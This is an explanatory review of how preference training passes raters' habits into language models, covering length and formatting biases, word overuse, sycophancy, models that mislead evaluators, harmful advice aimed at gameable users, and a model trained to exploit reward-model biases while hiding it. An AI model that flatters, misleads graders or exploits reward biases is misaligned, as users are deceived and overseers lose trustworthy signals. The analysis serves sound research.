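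The table describes the end point of ideal training, which a real policy may not reach. Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect more directly by generating several responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Generating more candidates amplified the bias already present in the scores. Agreement with the user's mistake became more common on prompts where agreeing responses scored higher on average, and rarer on prompts where corrections scored higher.

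Average scores can be misleading when β is small. Suppose every plain answer scores 0, while 99% of answers with lists score −0.1 and the other 1% score 2. Lists score lower on average, and with β at 1 their share falls from 50% to 49%. With β at 0.1, the exponential factor for the rare high scorers is so large that nearly every answer becomes one of them. Shapira and colleagues showed that a few exceptional responses can reverse the direction in which a feature changes.

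### Is the penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues attribute this exaggeration to the KL penalty. A single number, β, controls both how close the policy stays to the reference model and how varied its responses are. They propose giving variety its own weight. If that weight were 1 and the reference model were equally likely to write a list or not, a policy trained on raters who chose lists 65% of the time would write lists 65% of the time. In practice, they got the best results with less variety than this, because quality began to fall as variety increased.

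*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure towards a single answer comes from maximising the average reward, and that the KL penalty only pushes against it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) supports this by showing that without any penalty, the best policy always produces the top-scoring response, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this "preference collapse" and proposes a term that rewards variety.

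The two diagnoses are compatible. Maximising a score creates the pressure, and the usual penalty is a clumsy way to limit it because developers can't use it to encourage more variety without also tying the policy more closely to the reference model.

Exaggerating a majority can be useful. If raters choose the correct answer 65% of the time and the other choices are mistakes, developers would want the policy to give the correct answer nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, partly through random error. But the formula treats mistakes and differences in taste the same way. If raters are almost evenly divided between two synonyms, a model trained on their choices could end up using one of them nearly always.

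Developers can look for signs that optimisation has gone too far, but a habit that raters share is hard to find this way. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy on one reward model's scores and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first no longer carried over to the second, because the policy had begun to exploit the first model's quirks. If raters in both halves liked lists, however, both reward models would have learned to favour them, and the check would not have revealed the habit.

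### Does the model aim for the reward?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward in this kind of training strengthens whatever computations led to it. In his view, the trained network needn't represent reward as a goal or even have a concept of it. He thought people had misunderstood this, and reinforcement learning textbooks often describe an agent as trying to maximise its reward.

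His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment, the robot's network is probably processing the rubbish and the bin, so the update strengthens something like "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". The update can't strengthen a computation about the button if none helped produce the action. Similarly, a high score for a bulleted answer strengthens whatever produced the list, which could be a simple link between instructions and numbered steps, with no estimate of what a rater will think.

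Turner argued that selecting for policies that get high reward need not produce policies that aim for it, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training also selects for reaching red things. He added that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making this their overriding aim.

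*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post about Turner's argument, reports that one critic, the writer gwern, considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The boundary between learning habits and learning to plan is also not firm, since a simple training algorithm can produce a network that plans internally, and such a network could plan to get reward.

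But the dispute is mainly about whether a trained system would value the reward signal itself, for example by preferring a high score for an undone task to no score for a finished one. Modelling a rater requires much less. A model could estimate what a reader will notice and use the estimate to write a clearer answer without valuing its score. So Turner could be right about reward even if the policy contains a model of its raters.

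The best reply to Turner's argument, as it applies to raters, is that a pretrained language model may already compute, as it writes an answer, how a reader would react. The robot in his example may have no concept of buttons or trainers when its training begins, but a language model has already trained on teachers' comments, product reviews, exam marking schemes and arguments about who was fooled by what. If computing a reader's reaction contributes to a high-scoring response, the update can strengthen that computation just as it strengthens a link between instructions and lists. By Turner's own account of reinforcement, training could then build on a model of the rater. In 2025 he acknowledged that he hadn't understood this about language models when he made the original argument, and said that RLHF might well reinforce thoughts about reward.

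Pretraining may have given the reward model a representation of how convincing an answer would look to someone skimming it. If chosen and rejected responses differ on this feature, the reward model learns to score responses partly by it, along with length and layout.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides indirect evidence that what a model learns in pretraining can survive later training. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text reduced models' scores on a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effects of the added documents but didn't remove them. However, the documents were about AI, and the experiment didn't test whether feedback training uses what models have learned about people.

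Predicting what the rater likes may be the easiest way for a model to raise its score, depending on the training tasks. If raters reward only lists, a direct tendency to write lists is simpler. If they reward lists in instructions, comments in code and reassurance in medical answers, a model that learns each habit separately needs separate feedback for each. A model that already has an estimate of what readers like could use it to improve all three, and feedback on any of them could strengthen that estimate.

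*Physics of RL*, a blog post, explores a related idea with a toy model of reward-seeking, meaning that a policy reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. Its expected reward on a task is

p · S + (1 − p) · L

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward, S is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. A policy can get high reward with p near zero, and in the extreme case it simply memorises a good action for every training situation. But suppose reasoning about reward gives better results at first and transfers between tasks, while the specific skills hardly transfer at all. Reward-seeking then takes over once there are enough different tasks. The rarer it was at the start, the more tasks this requires.

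That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about transfer, and the author warns against taking the details seriously. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between tasks, so training on many tasks might strengthen general skills that have nothing to do with graders. The post cites cases of reward-seeking reasoning in practice. These cases are a reason to investigate further, but they don't show that the toy model explains the behavior.

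A rater's habit can become the model's habit without the model representing the rater. This can happen when some responses have a feature the rater tends to favour and others don't, the scores reflect that preference, and training updates the model towards higher-scoring responses. The same updates could also strengthen a representation of the rater if the model formed one in pretraining and it helps produce high-scoring answers. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out whether this happens.

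## Rater conventions found in trained models

Models pick up several measurable habits from feedback, including long answers, bulleted lists, frequent use of particular words, and flattery. Most of the experiments weren't designed to test whether a model represents its raters, but they are still relevant because we can work out the least a model would have to learn to show each habit.

### Length

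Feedback training usually makes answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. After PPO, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (people's choices between answers to open-ended questions), from 203 to 257 on Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (synthetic preferences between chat replies).

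The longer answers scored higher, but they could also have been better in other ways. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, only about 2% of the gain in reward appeared between answers of similar length. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit and so had little room to grow.

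Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here len(y) is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target length, 156 for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, whatever their content. The formula uses no information about any rater or the question. The table shows how often judges preferred each method's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning.

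| Dataset | PPO with a reward model | PPO with the length formula | Longest of eight answers, no further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The judges were simulated annotators running on OpenAI models, and they may themselves have preferred longer answers. But that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the model trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty made the difference. Padding with repetition would take the policy far from the reference model, so adding description is the way to write more with the smallest penalty. Without the penalty, answers became longer still and the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

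The model had presumably learned in pretraining what a fuller answer looks like, and a crude reward was enough to make it write one. A good win rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about its raters. The result doesn't show that ordinary RLHF teaches only length, though. The two WebGPT policies had similar win rates, but the one trained with a reward model wrote answers almost twice as long, so the two had learned different things.

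The reward models' reliance on length was also hard to remove. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of its ability to predict those raters' choices seems to have depended on length. The raters may have had good reasons to prefer longer answers, which often contain more information, but a reward model can learn the correlation without learning the reason for it.

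### Lists, bold text and jargon

Later experiments isolated single features more carefully. Zhang and colleagues took responses containing a certain format, removed only that format, and asked different graders to choose between the two versions. An unbiased grader would favour each version about half the time.

| Grader | Favours bold | Favours lists | Favours emoji | Favours links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
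| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| Zephyr, a DPO model used as a reward model | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |

Training on GPT-4's verdicts would encourage a policy to add emoji, while training on FsfairX's scores would discourage it. So a habit may indicate which grader a model was trained with, but little about people. Habits can also come from sources other than feedback. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold text from a reward model's training data, and the model still favoured bold text 57.5% of the time.

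Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared how reward models and people respond to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in answers. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite them again to remove it, so that both versions had passed through the same rewriter. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

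The reward models favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time. In a sample of their training data, raters had chosen the list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had one, almost exactly the mild preference in the earlier worked example. Part of the difference arises because the 89.5% figure measures how consistently the models favour lists, not how strongly. If a list adds 0.1 points to every answer, a reward model will favour the list in every pair where nothing else differs, although the Bradley–Terry formula treats a gap of 0.1 as a 52% preference.

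People also liked lists, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Across all five features, the presence of the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices, so the reward models favored features that these people, on average, mildly disliked.

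The judges weren't the raters who produced the training data, so some of the gap could reflect different tastes. But the original raters chose jargon only 54.4% of the time. A more likely explanation is that technical terms often come with expert content in ordinary data, so the reward model learns to reward both. When an experimenter adds the terms without the content, people notice that the response is no better, but the reward model still scores it higher. A policy trained on these scores could learn a preference for jargon that none of its raters had.

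Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version was the rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The added pairs showed that the surface feature didn't itself make a response better, but they contained no new information about raters.

### Favourite words

Chatbots also overuse certain words, most famously "delve". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for the cause by comparing a small Llama model before instruction and preference training (the base version) with the same model afterward (the trained version). Both versions continued the first halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts published in 2020, before AI-written text was common. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the trained version used it 51.4 times. Of the 814 words that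 the trained version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

The two versions differ in several kinds of training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference data. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer these words. They generated thousands of short abstracts, selected 30 pairs that matched in content and length but differed greatly in how often they used the words, and asked people which abstract in each pair they preferred. They recruited participants mainly from African countries where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire feedback workers in the Global South. An earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), used a similar design with 201 people in India.

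Participants chose the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time. With 4,039 ratings, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but it is far too small for any single rater to notice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. Ideal training would multiply the odds of the favoured wording by 2.6 with β at 0.1, or by about 120 with β at 0.02, both within the usual range. A factor of 120 is more than enough to account for "nuanced". This is only a plausibility check, since each pair differed in many words and Juzek and Ward had chosen pairs with unusually large differences.

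Juzek and Ward hid an instruction in the middle of two passages telling readers to click the left button, and they excluded the 158 of 400 participants who failed this check. Their result therefore describes the more careful readers. Feedback workers who skim may have different preferences, and a reward model would learn from those too.

Raters' tastes can also change. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained "delve" or any of 20 similar words, because "delve" had become notorious as a sign of AI writing and had provoked a backlash. A model that learned "delve" as a fixed convention would keep using it after readers came to dislike it, while a model that tracked readers' opinion of the word could drop it without further training.

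### Features inside reward models

Researchers have also looked for conventions in a reward model's internal activity. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents this activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. A feature may correspond to something recognisable, such as a web address. Researchers can then remove that feature and see how the score changes.

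The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* used sparse autoencoders to study a reward model of about 7 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's public preference data. Telling the user "you're right, I'm wrong" raised the score of answers to factual questions, such as who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. Removing three features related to admitting error brought the score back down, though not all the way. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer also raised its score, while web addresses and "I don't know" lowered it.

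A commenter traced two of these effects to the data. Among training pairs where only one response contained a web address, raters preferred the response with the address 199 times and the other one 940 times. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230. The chatbots that produced the data may have invented many of their links, in which case raters had a sensible reason to reject them. But a reward model can't open a link to check it, so it could learn from these ratings to penalize web addresses in general.

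The author studied only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, and described the reward model as weak and full of silly features. Another commenter thought that reading and editing high-scoring answers might have revealed the same habits without an autoencoder. The commenter who counted the links also suggested that the model might use better cues on ordinary responses and look crude only on artificial ones.

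A later paper, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), builds such features into the reward model, so that each has a visible weight in the score. One positive feature, labelled "guidance and support", responds to wording such as an offer of further help at the end of a reply, so it could reward a polite closing line that adds nothing. Another positive feature responds to mathematical reasoning, which looks closer to what raters would want.

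*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) starts from the data instead. GPT-4o reads a prompt and both responses, then infers why the annotator preferred the chosen one. It picks one sub-feature in each of five areas: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Each row of data then includes a reason, but GPT-4o only guesses it from the text, so it couldn't distinguish a pharmacist's choice from that of a reader who skimmed.

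All of this work describes what graders reward, and leaves open whether a policy trained on their scores represents them.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, looks more like attention to a person, because a model has to identify a user's opinion to agree with it.

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several production assistants, and found that people's recorded preferences favoured responses that matched the user's views. Earlier tests had found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size. Shapira and colleagues note that such evaluations show where sycophancy occurs but not why, and that it often remained unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or both made it worse.

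Raters don't always prefer flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues used prompts that expressed opinions, such as a suggestion that modern art is lazy. People chose the sycophantic answers, which praised the user and agreed heavily, only about half the time, so on average they had no preference. The reward models behaved much like the people, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose the sycophantic answers roughly 75–85% of the time.

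This doesn't contradict the 2023 finding, because an answer can share a user's view without gushing about it. It suggests that replacing human raters with AI judges could increase flattery. But those judges are now old models, and newer ones may have different preferences.

OpenAI blamed a weakened primary signal for the flattery in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. A made-up example shows how a small weakening could let users' clicks push a model into flattery. Suppose the primary signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.5 points, and users' clicks favour the flattering answer by 0.4. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that writes each kind equally often, the trained model flatters 27% of the time. If the primary signal's advantage shrinks to 0.3 points, the total favours flattery by 0.1 and the model flatters 73% of the time. This increase doesn't require users'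 preferences to change or the model to learn anything new about them.

A model can flatter users just by following a fixed convention, such as praising every question. To agree with them, it needs a convention that makes its response depend on the opinion in the prompt. A single rule, "support whatever view the user states", covers any opinion. To apply it, the model has to represent the user's claim, but it doesn't have to represent what the rater believes.

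In standard RLHF, the rater and the user are often different people. Suppose a user claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a contractor who knows better rates the replies. A model that predicted the rating from what the contractor knows would correct the user, while a model that followed a general rule of agreeing with users would agree. Ordinary sycophancy tests don't distinguish between these models, because they vary what the user says and don't specify what the rater knows.

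The remedy Shapira and colleagues propose also needs no account of the rater. They add a constraint that stops agreement from increasing during preference training. Among the policies that satisfy it, they choose the one closest to the policy ordinary training would produce. If sycophancy is a convention, constraining it directly is a reasonable way to control it.

### Convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that after feedback training, their models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted the models' wrong answers more often.

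In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the reading model with a reward model fitted to judgements on this task, and another with a reward model fitted to general chatbot comparisons.

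| Task and grader | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier, but the mistakes they faced were more convincing. The trained reading-comprehension model invented statistics and kept its arguments consistent, while the earlier one sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness rather than human feedback misled people far less.

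The programming result looks like the best candidate for a learned model of the rater, but it has a simpler explanation. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. Some of the trained model's incorrect programs later passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, none of which had been used in training. The researchers suggested that the model may have learned to predict and exploit people's tests. However, training rewarded programs that handle easy inputs, and people tend to test programs with easy inputs, so a model can pass their tests without representing how they choose them.

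In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code and argued that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, both answers and the argument without the passage, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The code also cut the passage that the policy read to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the resulting policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

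The team then corrected the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both networks the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model that could read it, and changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. When the team restored the missing-passage problems but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Even with those problems, then, the original pattern depended on the model or prompts.

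According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as part of the design, since people with little time can't check a long text either. This is a fair defence of a grader that hasn't read the passage, but it is less convincing for the policy. A model that can't see the relevant text can't earn reward by being right, so training can only improve how its guesses sound.

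The critique doesn't undermine the measurements of people's errors, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or dispute that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. The programming result also holds, but in a weaker form. The code had cut off about a third of the programming prompts, and a 384-token limit on each answer may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read, but nobody in this exchange retrained that model with the problems fixed. This evidence doesn't support the broader claim that a standard RLHF pipeline makes models better at misleading people. It supports the narrower claim that a policy can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its grader can't check the facts and the policy can't find them.

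A fixed convention could explain this finding without perspective modelling. The grader lacked the passage in every training example, just as no rater in the median-function example could run code, so a convention such as "support the answer with quotations and figures" would earn the same reward as a strategy based on what the grader couldn't see. Distinguishing the two would require a contrastive belief experiment that varies whether the policy believes its grader has the passage.

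### When the user is the rater

Chandna and colleagues distinguish feedback from annotators, whom a developer hires to judge answers, from feedback given by users. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that user feedback has already led to this in production systems. The distinction affects what a model can learn, because the prompt usually contains no information about an annotator, while a user who clicks thumbs-up also wrote the prompt and may have revealed a good deal in it.

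Williams and colleagues (2024) simulated users whose feedback a model could game, and found that the model developed harmful behaviour aimed at those users. This can happen without any reasoning about people, because the formula for the best policy sets the response probabilities separately for each prompt, so anything in the prompt that predicts the reward can change the response.

Suppose users ask for advice about a reckless investment, and the reward is the chance of a thumbs-up. One user in ten wants encouragement and gives it a thumbs-up 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a warning. The other nine give encouragement a thumbs-up 20% of the time, compared with 70% for a warning. If nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two groups, the average reward is 0.27 for encouragement and 0.68 for a warning. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives each reply equally often, the trained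 model encourages the investment less than 2% of the time.

Suppose the users who want encouragement typically write "I just need someone to believe in me". On prompts with that phrase, encouragement leads by 0.4, and the trained model gives it 98% of the time. On all other prompts, it gives encouragement less than 1% of the time. A developer who tested the model only on prompts without the phrase would see almost nothing wrong.

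The model appears to pick out victims because, during training, it tried both replies on both kinds of prompt, and the reward strengthened whichever reply scored higher on each. Linking a phrase to a reply is enough to produce this pattern, so targeted behaviour shows that the model depends on cues, but not whether it represents the user's wishes or beliefs.

Two other tests could give stronger evidence of whether a model relies on the phrase itself. In the first, the model learns from separate documents that a user is a professional investor testing its honesty, and that user then uses the same phrase. A model that relied on the phrase would still encourage the investment. In the second, a user reveals the same need through a sign that never appeared with feedback, such as saying that they asked five friends and ignored the four who objected. If the model targeted that user straight away,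 a learned phrase would be hard to accept as the explanation, although a general association between loneliness and reassurance might still produce the behavior.

### The least that each habit requires

| Finding | Simplest learning that would produce it | Evidence that would call for more |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers, lists, jargon and favourite words | Fixed convention | The habit stops when the model learns that its next grader dislikes it |
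| General flattery | Fixed convention | The model flatters only graders it expects to reward flattery |
| Agreement with the user | Convention with a cue, the user's stated view | The model sides with a rater whose knowledge contradicts the user |
| Convincing wrong answers | Fixed convention, such as adding evidence or handling easy inputs | The model invents evidence only when the grader can't check it |
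| Harmful replies aimed at certain users | Convention with a cue, such as a phrase in the prompt | The model targets users through signs that never appeared with feedback |

The middle column gives lower bounds. A model that agrees with users may be following a general rule or predicting how they would feel about a correction, and the measurements so far are compatible with both. For the first two rows, the evidence in the last column would establish verdict prediction but not perspective modelling, since a model can predict that a grader will dislike lists without representing why. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that goes beyond these simple habits by design. They trained it to exploit the biases of reward models while concealing that it does so.

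## How much a model learns from each piece of feedback

Suppose a company wants its model to follow ten house-style rules. Each rule has two options, such as using contractions or avoiding them, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible styles. Nobody has written the rules down, but the raters know them. A rater who compares two responses gives one of two verdicts, which can at best rule out half of the remaining styles. Finding the right style therefore takes at least ten comparisons, even if the company chooses them well. A rater who edits one response to follow the rules can show all ten at once.

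Feedback can be dense because raters give it often, judging every step, sentence or token instead of the whole response, or because each piece contains a lot of information. A thumbs-down on every sentence gives the model frequent feedback with little information in each piece, while a single written critique of a long conversation may contain a great deal. The difference also affects budgets, since Lambert puts the cost of even a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000.

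### The information in a label

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. An eight-point preference scale could carry three bits, but developers who reduce it to a choice between two responses keep at most one. A ranking of nine responses has 362,880 possible orders, so it could carry about 18.5 bits. The InstructGPT method split such a ranking into 36 pairs, which overlap because a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that fitting a reward model to whole rankings makes better use of a large dataset than splitting them into pairs, though both methods converge on the right scores.

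A verdict that anyone could have predicted carries almost no information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the amount that one comparison reveals about the score gap between two responses is

I = p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first response. Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information. It measures how precisely data can pin down a number, so its units aren't bits. It is 0.25 when the responses are equally good and 0.0066 when one leads by five points, which makes a comparison between equals worth about 38 comparisons at the wider gap.

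If raters compare two responses 100 times and the true gap between them is five points, there is about a 51% chance that they choose the better response every time. That result wouldn't show whether the gap was five points or ten. If the responses were equally good, 100 comparisons would typically be enough to estimate the gap to within 0.4 points. Rater mistakes reduce how much a model can learn from each label.

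An edit can carry far more than ten bits, but many of those bits have nothing to do with the rules. An editor who changes "can't" to "cannot" may be following a rule about contractions or fixing the rhythm of one sentence. The draft also has to give the editor a chance to apply each rule. For example, a response without any numbers can't show how the company writes them.

### How many comparisons, and which ones

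Real preferences involve more than ten features, and the features have different weights. Zhu and colleagues worked out how many comparisons are enough when the score is a weighted sum of d known features, r = u · h. Let u* be the true list of weights and û the list that best fits n comparisons. If the comparisons vary every feature, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖û − u*‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

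The left-hand side is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted score gaps over the pairs that raters compared. C is a constant, and γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a gap set by the assumed limits on the features and weights. The guarantee is weaker when those limits allow large gaps, because γ is then small.

The error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. It rises with roughly the square root of the number of features. With δ at 5%, a reward model with 4,000 features needs about 300 times as many labels as one with ten features to get the same guarantee.

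This is an upper limit on the error, and the proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the features stay fixed during training. The limit also applies only to score gaps between pairs like those in the data. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring one stays at least 0.1 points short of the best on average, however many comparisons there are. Lowering the scores of responses that the data cover poorly solves the problem, and they interpret the drift penalty in RLHF as a way to do this.

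Zhu and colleagues also describe how to choose the next comparison. A developer who wants to learn the weights should look for the pair whose difference in features, z, past comparisons have covered least. Formally, this is the pair with the largest value of

√( zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z )

where Σ summarises the feature differences seen so far. Suppose 90 of the last 100 pairs differed only in whether they used a list, and the other ten only in whether they used jargon. Another pair that differs in lists gets a value of 1.05, while one that differs in jargon gets 3.16, so the developer should ask about jargon.

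The formula doesn't include the score gap. p(1 − p) is largest when scores are close, so a developer would ideally choose responses that are about equally good overall but differ in a poorly tested feature. Comparing two nearly identical responses would teach the model almost nothing, even though their scores would also be close.

Ten pairs of responses, each differing in one rule, would be enough to learn the ten house-style rules. If the company instead compared responses written in random styles, each pair would differ in about five rules on average, and it would be unclear which of those differences led to the verdict.

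### Which part of a response earned the score

The same problem occurs within a single response. A low score on a 500-word answer doesn't show which sentence was at fault, and working this out is called credit assignment. The basic reinforcement learning update applies the same multiplier, the score minus a baseline, to every token in the response.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on automatic checks, compares several responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token in a right attempt gets a multiplier of 1.73, and each token in a wrong attempt gets −0.58. If a wrong attempt has nine good steps and one mistake, the tokens in all ten steps get −0.58. If all eight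 attempts fail, every multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Averaging over attempts recovers some of the missing detail. Suppose four of the eight attempts begin with the same line and three of them succeed, while only one of the other four does. The multipliers are now +1 for success and −1 for failure, so the shared line gets +1 three times and −1 once, an average of +0.5. It would get the same credit if the line itself were scored by its 75% success rate. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proved that this equivalence holds generally under mild assumptions, and found that attempts often share openings in practice. Correcting for how unevenly attempts share steps made training about twice as fast. But the effect depends on identical openings, so it doesn't help find a weak paragraph in the middle of an essay that no other attempt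 resembles.

By 2023 researchers were also asking people to judge individual parts of a response. Wu and colleagues did this with fine-grained feedback, and Lightman and colleagues with process supervision, which rewards each step of a solution. Lightman's team found that step-level rewards improved mathematical reasoning more than a single reward per problem did. But according to Sullivan and Koller, few developers have adopted learned models of step quality for reinforcement learning, because these models need costly human labels for every step and are easy for policies to exploit.

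### Turning written feedback into token-level targets

More recent methods get a signal for every token without asking anyone to label tokens. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the model as its own teacher. The model first answers a prompt x, and some feedback f arrives, such as an error message. The same model then re-reads its answer with the feedback in view, and the training signal for each token is

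A_t = log π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token and y_<t is everything before it in the answer. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the token's signal is −2.1. If the probability stays the same, the signal is zero. In one example, the prompt asked for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, the model wrote code that included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The signal was negative at the part of the code that included n. Training then makes the answers the model gives without the feedback more like those it would give with the feedback.

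A model trained this way on error messages reached 48.8% accuracy on a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. The advantage was less consistent when the grader supplied only a score and the method used the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failures. Self-distillation then averaged 70.2% across science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, but GRPO finished ahead on biology for both models tested. Hübotter and colleagues also found that larger models gained more, presumably because they are better at working out what the feedback implies.

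The feedback in those experiments came from programs. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied the method to users' follow-up messages. They simulated a user who liked concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. Fifty thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks could carry at most 50 bits of information, whereas a user can state two preferences in one message by asking for something shorter and less formal.

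The model that played the user also judged the results, so the experiment shows how quickly a policy can satisfy one consistent critic. It doesn't measure how many labels the messages saved, because it compared the trained model with the untrained one, not with one trained on clicks. Gains from real users were smaller. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 conversations that another team had filtered for signs of feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, or to 50.7% with unfiltered conversations. A smaller model improved much more on that test but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts.

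The model may well represent what the user wants when it re-reads its answer with the user's message in view. But the update changes the answers it gives without that message, and learning a habit of writing short, casual summaries would be enough to produce that change. When Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed the simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style too. Since this took further training, either a habit or a representation of the user's wishes could explain it.

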